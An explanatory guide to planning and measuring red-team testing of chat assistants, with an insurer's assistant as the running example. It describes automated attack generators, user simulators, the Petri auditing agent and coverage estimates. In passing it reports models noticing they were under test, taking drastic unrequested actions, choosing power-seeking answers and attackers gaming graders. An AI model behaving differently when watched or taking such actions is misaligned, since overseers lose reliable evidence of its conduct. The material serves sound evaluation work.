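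One conversation provides very little information about a cell's failure rate, but it also counts toward the results for its rule, intensity, use and group. Each rule gets about 400 conversations, enough to estimate a failure rate of 10 percent to within 3 percentage points, and each group gets about 333. Each combination of a rule and a group gets only about 17, too few for a useful estimate. Weidinger and colleagues advise planning the sample around the comparisons the organizer intends to make, since the sample has to grow with the number of combinations that need their own result.

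She may not need every cell. STAR assigned a group only for hate speech and stereotypes. If only two of the 20 rules need a group, those two have 720 cells (2 × 3 × 5 × 24) and the other 18 have 270 (18 × 3 × 5). With 990 cells in total, the same 8,000 conversations provide about eight per cell.

An organizer with a much smaller budget can settle for pairwise coverage, which includes every pair of values at least once. For the full grid, this takes at least 480 conversations, because there are 20 × 24 pairs of a rule and a group, and each conversation can include only one. Exactly 480 is enough if the intensity and use vary from one conversation to the next. *ASTRAL* (2025), an automated safety-testing method, crosses categories of harm with writing styles and persuasion techniques, and can use pairwise selection to choose among the combinations. *STELLAR* (2026) uses more features, which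 makes a full grid impractical, and one of the methods in its comparisons is based on combinations of four features.

Pairwise coverage leaves most combinations of three or more features untested. The 480 conversations can include at most a third of the grid's 1,440 combinations of rule, intensity and group, and at most a fifth of its 2,400 combinations of rule, use and group. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, points out that this approach assumes most failures involve only a few features.

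Good evidence from ordinary software supports that assumption. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, studies between 1999 and 2004 traced most failures to one or two factors, and progressively fewer to three or more. But NIST warns that testing pairs is not enough and recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors. In a grid with only four features, covering every combination of four means testing all 7,200 cells.

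Chat models may fit even less well with the assumption that failures depend on at most two features. STAR's result for stereotypes about women of color involved three: a rule, a race and a gender. If race and gender had been separate features, a pairwise test might have included Black women only under a medical rule, missing the rule on stereotypes. STAR partly avoided this by treating each combination of race and gender as a single group.

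A software bug of the kind NIST describes usually appears whenever the right conditions occur together, but a chat model may fail only some of the time. If it fails in 10 percent of conversations with a certain rule and group, a single conversation has a 90 percent chance of missing the problem, so a pair can count as covered even though its problem went unnoticed. Seventeen conversations would have about an 83 percent chance of revealing it.

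### Keeping part of the budget for free exploration

An organizer can combine the two approaches by assigning topics for most conversations and leaving the rest open. None of these studies tested how to divide conversations between the two, so the following split of 8,000 conversations is only a starting point.

| Part | Conversations | What testers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Free exploration | 1,600 | The purpose and safety limits, but no topics or examples |
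| Assigned topics | 5,600 | A cell from the grid |
| Follow-up | 800 | New topics from the first two parts |

Testers should explore freely before they see the organizer's list of topics, with a cap on conversations per person. Some should try to break the model, and others should use it for things they need, because the red teams missed ordinary requests for advice. Specialists may also want some freedom in the assigned part. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that experts who find their assigned parameters too restrictive can treat them as a starting point.

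Whoever reviews the free conversations must be able to create new labels, or unfamiliar failures will be overlooked under "Other". Suppose one of the insurer's testers asks which of two health plans to choose and mentions halfway through that she is pregnant. The assistant recommends the plan with poor maternity coverage. The grid has rows for explaining bills and describing symptoms but none for recommending a plan. The organizer first checks whether the failure recurs with different wording. If it does, she adds a row for plan recommendations and uses part of the follow-up budget to test them with other users, languages and medical needs.

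The tester's original conversation shouldn't count toward the new row's failure rate, since the row was added only because that conversation failed. The organizer should also report the free and assigned parts separately, because the free part yields a list of problems, while the assigned part can yield failure rates for each rule or group under the stated instructions. If she adds rows after testing one model and before testing the next, she should compare the two only on the rows both were tested on, or run the new rows on the older model too.

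## Generating test conversations with language models

Suppose the insurer's organizer has just added plan recommendations to her grid and wants 500 conversations about them by tomorrow. A language model can write them in minutes. It can also send the assistant prompts designed to make it fail, or play a member and keep the conversation going for twenty turns. But model-written text has its own patterns, and training a model to find failures can make its prompts less varied.

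### The basic loop

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that many later systems build on, and tests it on a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. One language model writes a prompt, the chatbot replies, and a classifier checks whether the reply is a failure. This loop repeats, and nobody has to write prompts or read replies while it runs. With a classifier for offensive language, the method found tens of thousands of offensive replies.

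The simplest generators get only an instruction, perhaps with a few examples. Others are trained with reinforcement learning, which uses the classifier's score as a reward and makes high-scoring prompts more likely. Perez and colleagues also changed the instructions to find phone numbers that the chatbot gave out as its own and private text from its training data, but a person first had to think of looking for these.

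The loop can find only failures that its classifier can detect. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, add that a team with a good classifier for some failure could use it to filter the model's replies, and would gain little from the search. They propose starting earlier, by sampling widely from the model's output and having people label a varied selection. People labeled 20,000 statements from a version of GPT-3 as true or false by common knowledge, and the team added a third label because many statements were neither. When the researchers instead used a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims, the generator learned to write toxic nonsense, which the classifier reliably labeled as false.

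### Mode collapse

Reinforcement learning trains a generator to maximize its average reward. Suppose the generator has found one prompt that succeeds 96 percent of the time and twenty others that succeed 60 percent of the time. If it always writes the best prompt, its average reward is 0.96. If it spends half its attempts on the other twenty, the average falls to 0.78. Training therefore pushes the generator toward writing near-copies of one prompt, which is called mode collapse, even though the evaluator would learn much more from all 21. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the generator moves too far from the original model. This can slow the collapse but doesn't reward new ideas.

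Casper and colleagues tested what happens without a reward for variety. They trained a generator to write prompts that get toxic text from GPT-2-xl, a small early language model. The reward combined a classifier's confidence that the output was toxic with the distance between the embeddings of the prompts in each batch. With this reward, an average of 31 percent of the outputs were toxic, compared with less than 1 percent when the model wrote without a prompt. When the researchers removed the reward for distance, the generator wrote almost nothing but the words "would" and "you", and none of the outputs were toxic, so a generator that repeats itself may not be repeating prompts that work.

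Even with the reward for variety, many prompts repeated the same phrases in ways that few users would, and the prompts were often about the same few sensitive topics, such as gender and the police.

### Novelty, grids and assigned goals

The simplest way to discourage a generator from repeating itself is to reduce its reward when it does. Casper and colleagues compared prompts within a batch, while other methods also compare them with earlier batches. Generators can exploit this reward too. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, found that a generator could easily make its prompts look more diverse by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized long prompts.

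Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a grid that crosses kinds of harm with styles of attack. Each cell keeps the best prompt found for it so far. A language model takes a prompt from the grid and alters it to suit a particular cell, and the new prompt replaces that cell's current one only if it works better. Because each prompt is compared only with others for the same cell, a very effective one can't displace prompts in the rest of the grid.

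Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, apply the same principle to training by rewarding several specialized attackers for producing the assigned harm in the assigned style. They report 27.6 percent better coverage of harms and styles than earlier methods. This comparison favors their method, because the earlier attackers were not trained to fill a grid. The categories are also broad. Medical, legal and financial advice share one of the 14 kinds of harm, so a full grid might contain nothing about medicine doses for children.

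At OpenAI, Beutel and colleagues separate the choice of goals from the search for prompts. A language model first invents thousands of goals or extracts them from older attacks, and each goal has its own criterion for success. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve these goals. For each goal, the attacker writes a series of prompts and receives a higher reward for those that differ from its previous ones. The researchers multiply this reward by the reward for success, so the attacker can't make up for repetition with a higher success rate.

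Researchers tested several methods against GPT-4 Turbo, using 654 goals taken from an Anthropic dataset of people's attempts to get unsafe replies. The diversity score is the average distance between the prompts' embeddings, where 0 means all the prompts are alike.

| Method | Diversity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, no training | 0.24 | 1% |
| Reward for success | 0.02 | 96% |
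| Reward for success and novelty | 0.08 | 69% |
| Assigned goals, one prompt at a time | 0.11 | 89% |
| Assigned goals, series of differing prompts | 0.15 | 86% |

These success rates count any reply that OpenAI's moderation software flagged, even if it didn't meet the attacker's assigned goal. The last method seems to offer the best balance by that measure, but it met the assigned goal only 3 percent of the time, and the one above it 15 percent. The attackers had mostly learned to get any unsafe reply they could from the model. An evaluator who counted every assigned goal as tested would greatly overestimate her coverage.

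Prompts from the method that rewarded novelty looked fairly uniform to the researchers, even though they scored higher for diversity. The method's success rate also varied widely between three training runs. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker may learn to exploit weaknesses in the grader instead of the target, so someone should read a sample of the attacks graded as successful.

### Attackers that narrow as they adapt

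Developers can also train the attacker and the target in turns, so that each adapts to the other. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that this made attacks less diverse, and that two techniques meant to preserve variety didn't solve the problem. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (November 2026), Tava measured the loss of diversity in three training runs with small open-weight models. The attacker's reward depended only on whether its attacks succeeded. After every two rounds of attacker training, the target learned to refuse attacks that had worked.

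Tava regularly had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 harmful requests, and measured the average distance between prompts for the same request. By the end, this distance had fallen by 37 to 39 percent, and near-copies had risen from at most 4.5 percent of prompt pairs to between 13 and 21 percent. The first prompt worked against the original target for between 0 and 4 percent of requests at the start, and for between 58 and 85 percent at the end.

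This is much milder than the collapse onto two words. The attackers also didn't drop any of the requests, because Tava assigned them. By the end, for every request, at least one of the eight prompts worked. But the attackers' ways of asking became less varied. One of seven families of attack accounted for 14 percent of successes early in training and 63 percent at the end.

The prompts grew longer, and long prompts tend to have more similar embeddings, so length may explain part of the measured loss of diversity. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the loss was 28 to 32 percent. The decision to stop training also came after diversity had fallen, which may exaggerate the result. The experiment had no comparison group with a fixed target, so it can't show whether adaptation caused the narrowing or whether the reward for success would have been enough on its own.

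In two of the runs, diversity rose at first, at one point to 66 percent above its starting level. An evaluator who checked only the first few rounds would have concluded that the attacker's prompts were becoming more varied. Evaluators should measure diversity throughout and save prompts from early versions of the attacker, since later versions may no longer produce similar ones.

### Having a model play the user

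Most of these methods produce single prompts. To continue the conversation, an evaluator can give a user simulator a goal, such as appealing a refused claim, and perhaps a description of the user. The conversation ends when the simulator signals that it has finished or at a maximum length.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely 24 simulators match real users. The researchers took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, extracted each user's goal and had every simulator pursue the same goals with another chatbot. A language model then described how the user behaved in each conversation, such as how they made requests, gave background information and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how real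 and simulated users were spread across them.

Fifteen people tested the clusters by picking the odd one out of three descriptions, two of which came from the same cluster. They were right 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

In the table, 0 means simulated users were spread across the clusters exactly as real users were. The first row compares real users with other real users who had similar goals.

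| Who plays the user | Gap in coding | Gap in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| UserLM-8b, a small model trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4, chosen at random | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro or UserLM-8b, chosen at random | 0.251 | 0.401 |

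Even the best simulators differed much more from real users than real users differed from each other. In coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated some behavior well, such as rejecting a solution or asking for an alternative. But it was rarely as terse and businesslike as many real users were, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that they seldom expressed. An insurer that relied on such a simulator might never see a terse message like "bad indigestion since lunch".

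Larger models weren't reliably better at simulating users. UserLM-8b came closest to real users' writing, but it was trained on WildChat, which overlaps with the test data. Alternating between two simulators helped slightly if they behaved differently. Many behaved alike, so getting the same result with a second simulator may add little evidence.

Some of the gap between simulated and real users may come from the models they talked to. WildChat's users talked to older ChatGPT models, while the simulators talked to a 2026 model, and people react differently to different answers. The comparison between real users doesn't have this problem, since both groups come from WildChat. The difference in models seems unlikely to explain the extra thanks and greetings, but it could affect how often users complain or correct a mistake.

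Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduce this difference in *MIRRORBENCH* by making the chatbot follow the course of the original conversation. They tested six simulators on 795 conversations from four public datasets. Simulators that a model judge rated as realistic could still differ from people in the variety of their vocabulary, especially in conversations built around clarifying questions. Changing the judge also changed the scores and sometimes the ranking of similar simulators.

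Imperfect simulators may still rank chat models correctly. Hathidara and colleagues describe the earlier project SimulatorArena, in which simulators with user profiles ranked assistants much as people did in math tutoring and document writing. Mehri and colleagues cite the same project, among other evidence, to argue that simulators estimate performance poorly. Both claims can be true, because a simulator that is too lenient could raise every model's score without changing the order.

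### More detailed users

A simulator given only the user's goal has to fill in the rest of the user's behavior. In a later paper, *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to describe the user's task in a real conversation and how the user went about it. During training, they repeatedly simulated the conversation from a description, compared the result with the original and used the differences to improve the description. This replaced vague phrases such as "goal-oriented" with instructions that a simulator could follow, such as revealing requirements one at a time.

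A model judge rated conversations based on these descriptions for similarity to the original user's behavior, and they averaged 4.95 on a scale from 1 to 10. Conversations based on descriptions by GPT-5.5, a far larger model, averaged 3.90. The gap between real and simulated groups of users was also smaller with the trained model's descriptions (0.273) than with the untrained version's (0.315). These figures come from only 700 conversations, 200 of which were themselves simulated, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. All the conversations were in English.

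The researchers tested whether a description works for a new task by taking it from one of a person's conversations and using it to simulate another of that person's conversations. The simulation resembled the person modestly more than one based on a stranger's description. Even a stranger's description was better than none, because it made the simulator behave less like an assistant. An insurer without chat records could therefore take such descriptions from public logs and combine them with its own tasks.

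### Agents that run the whole test

An auditing agent is a model that plays the user and also sets up the situation. Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, starts from short written instructions called seeds. A seed describes a scenario and what to look for, such as whether a model reveals private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. According to Anthropic, the auditor can write the system prompt, send messages, invent tools and their results, and go back to an earlier point to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript.

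People still choose the scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how its researchers collect ideas from real incidents, published research and conversations with colleagues. They draft seeds, drop any that are redundant or unclear, and try the rest on a few models, including older ones that misbehave more readily. They then read the transcripts and revise any seed the auditor misunderstood. When seeds were vague, the auditor filled in the missing details implausibly.

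Bloom, another open-source tool from Anthropic, needs less preparation because the researcher describes one behavior, such as flattery, and a model invents the scenarios. This makes it easier to test a behavior in many situations, but someone still has to choose the behavior.

The January 2026 version of Petri had 181 seeds. Anthropic ran each seed once with each of two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts per model, and three judges scored every transcript. The 1,086 scores per model aren't independent, because they cover only 181 scenarios. Anthropic also warns that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could provoke a given behavior, a number that is largely arbitrary. Petri can help evaluators compare models on the same seeds, but they can't use it to estimate how often a model deceives real users.

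Models sometimes noticed that Petri was testing them. Anthropic therefore made the seeds more specific and added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's actions and triggers a rewrite if one looks unrealistic. On Claude models, the two changes together led to a median drop of 47.3 percent in how often models mentioned a test in their reasoning. Models may also have suspected a test less often without mentioning it, but Anthropic had no firm evidence of this.

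The researchers had hidden opportunities for misconduct among routine material to make the scenarios more realistic, but some models overlooked them. Several models' scores for drastic actions that nobody had requested then fell, which a reader who saw only the scores might mistake for greater caution.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). According to its *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs now works on Petri with the UK AI Security Institute's red team and supplies more than 170 seeds. An insurer could add its own seeds, such as one in which a caller claims to be a member's daughter.

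### Human-written and model-written questions

A dataset that Anthropic published in 2022 allows a direct comparison of human-written and model-written questions. It contains about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 topics, such as whether a model would seek power or cooperate with other AI systems. People wrote about a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest. If the two sets of questions measure the same tendencies, a model should answer them similarly.

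Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25 percent of the human-written questions about power-seeking and 88 percent of the model-written ones, a difference of 63 percentage points. Across all 16 topics, the difference averaged 23 points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. The embeddings of the power-seeking questions formed two separate clusters, and a straight boundary could separate 99 percent of the questions by whether a person or a model wrote them. The human-written and model-written questions differed in formality and subject matter, but people who read a random sample found it hard to tell them apart.

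The human-written questions weren't necessarily better. Both groups included questions with missing options or wrong answer keys, and a model grader gave the model-written ones an average of 8.1 out of 10 and the human-written ones 7.2. When a newer language model later rewrote the dataset, the difference in answers shrank to 2 or 3 points, but only if the instructions included topics taken from the human-written questions. A better writing model alone therefore didn't reproduce what people had chosen to ask about.

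The 63 points show that the choice of writer can reverse a conclusion, but they don't measure how much the results of an ordinary chat test would change, because these questions ask a model what it would do. An evaluator who generates most of her test with a language model should therefore compare it with a small human-written batch for the same cells of the grid.

### Can automation replace human testers?

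Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analyzed 214,271 attempts to solve 30 puzzles on Crucible, a website run by their employer, the security company Dreadnode. In each puzzle, users try to make a model reveal hidden text or break some other fixed rule, and software checks whether they succeeded. Users who automated at least some of their attempts on a puzzle solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked entirely by hand.

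Much of this difference may come from effort. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8. In one successful session, a program failed 613 times before it got the hidden text, long after most people would have given up. Users also chose whether to automate, and those who could write a program may have been more skilled to begin with. Successful manual sessions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, but few people would write a program for a puzzle they could solve quickly by hand. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge this last bias and recommend that people devise strategies and use programs to test the variations.

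The study supports automation for the insurer's security team, which knows exactly which records must stay private. It offers little help to the staff doctor, who wants to find dangerous replies that she hasn't thought of. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects more generally to treating red teaming as a hunt for as many clever "gotcha" flags as possible. It recommends that testers from different fields look for bad assumptions in the product and the organization behind it, which an automated attacker wouldn't examine.

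Critics also point out that people decide which harms automated testers look for, and Gaikwad made a similar argument about harms missing from benchmarks. The review by Feffer and colleagues supports this, since it could sort automated methods by whether people had given them explicit guidance about harm, implicit guidance or both. A practitioner interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) said that experts from many fields have to supply the first examples and principles, because an automated tool has nothing to start from in a new field. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that relying too much on automation can give testers less say in how they work, which makes their expertise less useful.

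The evidence for preferring human testers to language models consists mostly of interviews and arguments about how the tools work. It doesn't show that people would find more new kinds of failure for the same money. People also work from lists, and the human red teams that Weidinger and colleagues compared had done very little testing of everyday advice.

Automated searches can also find failures without hostile questions. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) tested assistants that answer questions about meetings, using only what a participant might naturally ask. A system that learned from earlier results found 2.5 times as many failures per question as random questioning did. But it looked only for answers that the meeting transcript didn't support, which was already a known kind of fault, and the comparison didn't include human testers.

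A fairer experiment would give people and an automated system the same budget and the same short description of the product, without a list of harms. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each conversation would then count the distinct kinds of failure. They could also check whether the people or the system had found the problems that users reported after launch.

Until someone runs such an experiment, the insurer can use each method for the tasks where evidence supports it. Doctors, interpreters and members would supply the first situations. A language model could write 50 variations of each, using a different description of the user every time, and a simulator could continue the more promising conversations. People would then read some failures and some apparent successes from every group, and add any new kind of problem to the list before the next round.

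## Measuring coverage and deciding when to stop

After several rounds of testing, the insurer has thousands of conversations and many recorded failures, and its managers want to know whether to pay for another round. They can't decide from the failure rate, because it reflects only the faults that the tests reached. An evaluator can count how many items on a written test list she has covered, measure how much the prompts differ from each other, or check how often testers find the same failures again. Only the last method lets her estimate how many failures remain undiscovered.

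### Counting items on a list

The simplest measure is the share of a stated list that the test reaches:

coverage = items tested / items on the list

If the insurer's conversations fill 432 of the 576 combinations in its grid, coverage is 75 percent. The evaluator can also add up the shares of real use that the tested items account for. In the earlier example, testing the assistant only on advice and coding covered two of three strata, or 67 percent, and 95 percent of real use. But it missed the language in which about 40 percent of the failures occurred.

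The result also depends on when an item counts as covered. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many of six threat categories an automated attacker activated. Such a score doesn't distinguish a model that resisted every attack in a category from one that nobody attacked there. An evaluator can separate these cases by publishing the number of conversations tested and the number of failures found for each item. The paper's other measures include the number of distinct vulnerabilities confirmed per unit of time and the distance of new attacks from known ones.

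No count of this kind can reveal an item missing from the list, as Gaikwad argued about lists of harms.

### Measuring spread with embeddings

Because prompts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, an evaluator can also measure variety without a list of categories. The usual distance between prompts i and j is dᵢⱼ = 1 − sᵢⱼ, where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

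The most common measure of spread is the mean pairwise distance, which averages over every pair among n prompts:

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ dᵢⱼ

For cluster entropy, a program first groups the prompts into clusters. If f is the share of prompts in each cluster, the entropy is

H = −Σ f log f

The exponential of H is an effective number of clusters. It equals 10 when ten clusters are the same size, and is only slightly above 1 when one of the ten holds nearly everything.

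*The Vendi Score* (2022) borrows this idea from ecologists, who measure the diversity of species the same way, but doesn't need clusters. The evaluator puts the similarities between all pairs of prompts into a table, divides it by n and calculates its eigenvalues, λ, which add up to 1 and show how much of the set lies along each independent direction. The score is

V = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The Vendi Score measures the effective number of distinct prompts in a set of n. It ranges from 1, if all the prompts are identical, to n, if they have nothing in common. Two prompts with a similarity of 0.95 count as 1.12 distinct prompts, and two with a similarity of 0.5 count as 1.75.

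The measures can disagree sharply. Suppose each of three tests has 100 prompts, prompts on the same subject have identical embeddings, and prompts on different subjects have similarity 0. In this simplified case, the Vendi score equals the effective number of clusters.

| Test | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 subjects, 10 prompts each | 0.91 | 10 |
| 50 subjects, 2 prompts each | 0.99 | 50 |
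| 10 subjects, one with 91 prompts | 0.17 | 1.6 |

Going from 10 subjects to 50 hardly changes the mean distance, because with 10 subjects most pairs already come from different subjects. An evaluator who tracked only the mean might think the extra 40 subjects had added almost nothing.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, found a similar problem in practice. They built sets of 10,000 items that differed in only one respect: the number of subjects, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how different the subjects were from each other. They then tested whether each of 21 measures ranked the sets in the right order. On sentences from Wikipedia, graph entropy had an average correlation of 0.88 with the right order, and the Vendi score had 0.77. Graph entropy is based on how evenly each text's distances to all the others are distributed.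 Mean pairwise distance did worse than both, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

The test used single English sentences, so the ranking of measures might differ for long conversations. The results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance detected additional subjects poorly with one model and reasonably well with another, and a model designed to capture writing style couldn't detect differences in subject. An evaluator should keep the embedding model and the number of prompts the same when comparing two tests.

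Embeddings can also show how far a test is from real use. Kaur compared the prompts of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to each other but only 0.055 to the queries. They occupy a small region away from ordinary conversation, as expected for sets of attacks. The comparison can't show whether they resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

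### Different words, same failure

A test can score well on all of these measures and still find the same fault repeatedly. *RedTopic* (2025) reports that two automated attack methods varied their words and sentences widely but reused the same harmful topics. One of these methods rewards its generator for varying words and sentences. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that prompts with different embeddings may share a style of attack or a kind of harm.

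Suppose the insurer's testers write 50 messages about a heart attack. One user blames a spicy dinner, another asks for antacids in Vietnamese, and a third wants to know whether a gym membership covers massages for a sore arm. The prompts are far apart in the embedding space, but the assistant fails on all 50 because it never asks about other symptoms. Prompts that are close together can also expose different failures. If two questions about a feverish child differ only in the child's age, three years in one and three months in the other, a model could overstate the urgency of the first and understate the urgency of the second.

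The evaluator should measure how varied the failures are, as well as the prompts. RedTopic embeds each prompt together with its reply to identify the harmful topic. It may be more useful to write one sentence about what went wrong in each failed conversation, embed those sentences, group the similar ones and have a person check the groups. Each group is then a candidate failure type, and the evaluator can count how often it occurs.

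### The Good–Turing estimate

These counts contain information about failure types that nobody has seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during their work on the German Enigma cipher, and Good published it in 1953. If s failure types have occurred exactly once among n failures, the missing mass, which is the probability that the next failure belongs to a new type, is about

s / n

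To see why, suppose the insurer's evaluator tests 2,000 conversations and sorts the 100 failures into 22 types:

| How often the type occurred | Types | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 9 | 9 |
| Twice | 5 | 10 |
| Three times or more | 8 | 81 |
| Total | 22 | 100 |

She can take each failure off the list in turn and check whether its type still appears among the other 99. Nine of the 100 failures are the only ones of their type, so each would have revealed a new type if it had come last. About 9 percent of further failures should therefore belong to new types.

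She can also divide by all 2,000 conversations instead of only the failures, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) does when only some of the items in a sample are of interest. The result is 9/2,000, so about 0.45 percent of further conversations should reveal a new type of failure. If the developer fixed all 22 known types without causing new ones, the failure rate would fall from 5 percent to about 0.45 percent.

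The estimate doesn't give the number of missing types. The same 0.45 percent could come from one type that affects one conversation in 220 or from a thousand much rarer types. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, consider this an advantage for deciding whether to release software. Ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen, so the probability of meeting a defect matters more than the number of defects.

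The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the failures. If she counts a wrong dose of each medicine as its own type, 40 of the 100 failures might be the only one of their type, and the estimate would rise from 9 to 40 percent. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) describes the same difficulty in ordinary software, where it often isn't obvious whether two crashes have the same cause. The evaluator should write the sorting rule before testing, for example that two failures are the same type if one correction would probably fix both. A second person should then sort a sample of the failures independently.

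### An upper bound that often fails

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call s/n a conservative upper bound on the missing mass. Their argument is that some types seen once are common types that happened to turn up only once, so counting every one of them as a sign of unseen types makes the estimate too high on average. They tested this with a simulated program that had 20 equally common bugs:

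| Reports | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples where the estimate was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

The average estimate was slightly above the average true value, as they had proved. But an evaluator has only one sample, and with 25 reports the estimate was below the true value in 47 percent of samples, which makes it unreliable as a safety limit.

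Even the 89 percent in the last row is less reassuring than it looks, because all 20 bugs had already turned up in about 89 percent of those samples, so the estimate could not be too low. In the rest, at least one bug was missing, which made the true value at least 5 percent. The estimate would have reached 5 percent only if five bugs had been seen exactly once, and the average was fewer than one. The estimate was therefore too low in practically every sample where a bug remained.

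Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that the estimate is noisy and suggest adding a margin of error. One such margin appears in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, who use Turing's idea to study why models make up facts. If the n observations are independent, then with probability at least 1 − γ, the true missing mass differs from s/n by no more than

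1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 1,000 failures and 95 percent confidence, γ is 0.05 and the margin is 0.001 + 0.160, or about 16 percentage points. If 90 of the 1,000 failures were each the only one of its type, the estimate would be 9 percent, but the true value could be anywhere from zero to 25 percent. Narrowing the margin to one percentage point would take about 257,000 failures.

This guarantee has to hold for any mix of failure types, so the usual error is much smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that even for the least favorable mix, the average squared error is only about 0.61/n. With 1,000 failures, the typical error is about 2.5 points. With the 100 failures in the insurer's example, it is about 8 points, nearly as large as the estimate. The evaluator can use s/n to judge whether the search is still finding new types of failure, but she shouldn't promise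 that the risk is below s/n.

### Comparing what two teams found

Two teams that search separately provide another estimate. Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, then seeing how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the reasoning behind this method, called capture-recapture. If every fish is equally likely to end up in either catch, the tagged share of the second catch should equal the tagged share of the whole lake. For failure types, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers the two teams found and m the number both found. Then m/n₂ ≈ n₁/N, so the total is about

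N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 40 failure types and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 12 = 100. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 types, so about 42 remain undiscovered.

Now suppose both teams are nurses from the same city. They have seen similar patients, so they think of many of the same questions and share 20 types instead of 12.

| Types found by both teams | Estimated total | Types known | Share apparently found |
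|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 83% |

The nurses have found fewer types than the more varied teams, but their search looks nearly finished. Testers who think alike make coverage look better than it is. A common correction for small samples adds 1 to each count before dividing and then subtracts 1 from the result. It gives 97 and 60 here, so it doesn't solve this problem.

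The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) discusses an earlier attempt to count the links between mathematical results by searching for citations in two ways, by label and by name. Authors usually cite a result in only one way, so the two searches found few of the same links, which inflated the estimated total. The insurer's estimate would be inflated in the same way if one team were assigned billing and the other symptoms. Assigning topics spreads the work well, but it makes the overlap between teams useless for this estimate.

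Even teams that work independently will underestimate the total if some failures are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 types of failure, and each of two teams has an 80 percent chance of finding each of 30 easy ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of 70 hard ones. Each team finds about 31 types, of which about 20 are shared, so the estimated total is only 48. Together the teams have found about 42 of the 100 types, but they would think only about 6 remain.

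Software testers have developed versions that allow for such differences. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses one that lets bugs vary in difficulty and crowdworkers vary in skill. In its worked example, six batches of reports contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear in only one batch, and the method predicts 24 in total. Its estimate of the hard bugs still depends on the bugs that someone found.

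### Planting known faults

An evaluator can measure testers' success directly by hiding faults for them to find, a method that *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes for software security. The insurer could make a private copy of its assistant and give it 20 faults, such as an outdated emergency number or a rule that reveals a member's address to anyone who claims to be a spouse. If testers find 12 of the 20 planted faults and 45 that were already there, they probably found about 60 percent of the existing faults too, which suggests that there are 75 existing faults in total. This assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the existing ones, but faults that staff can think of are likely to be easier.

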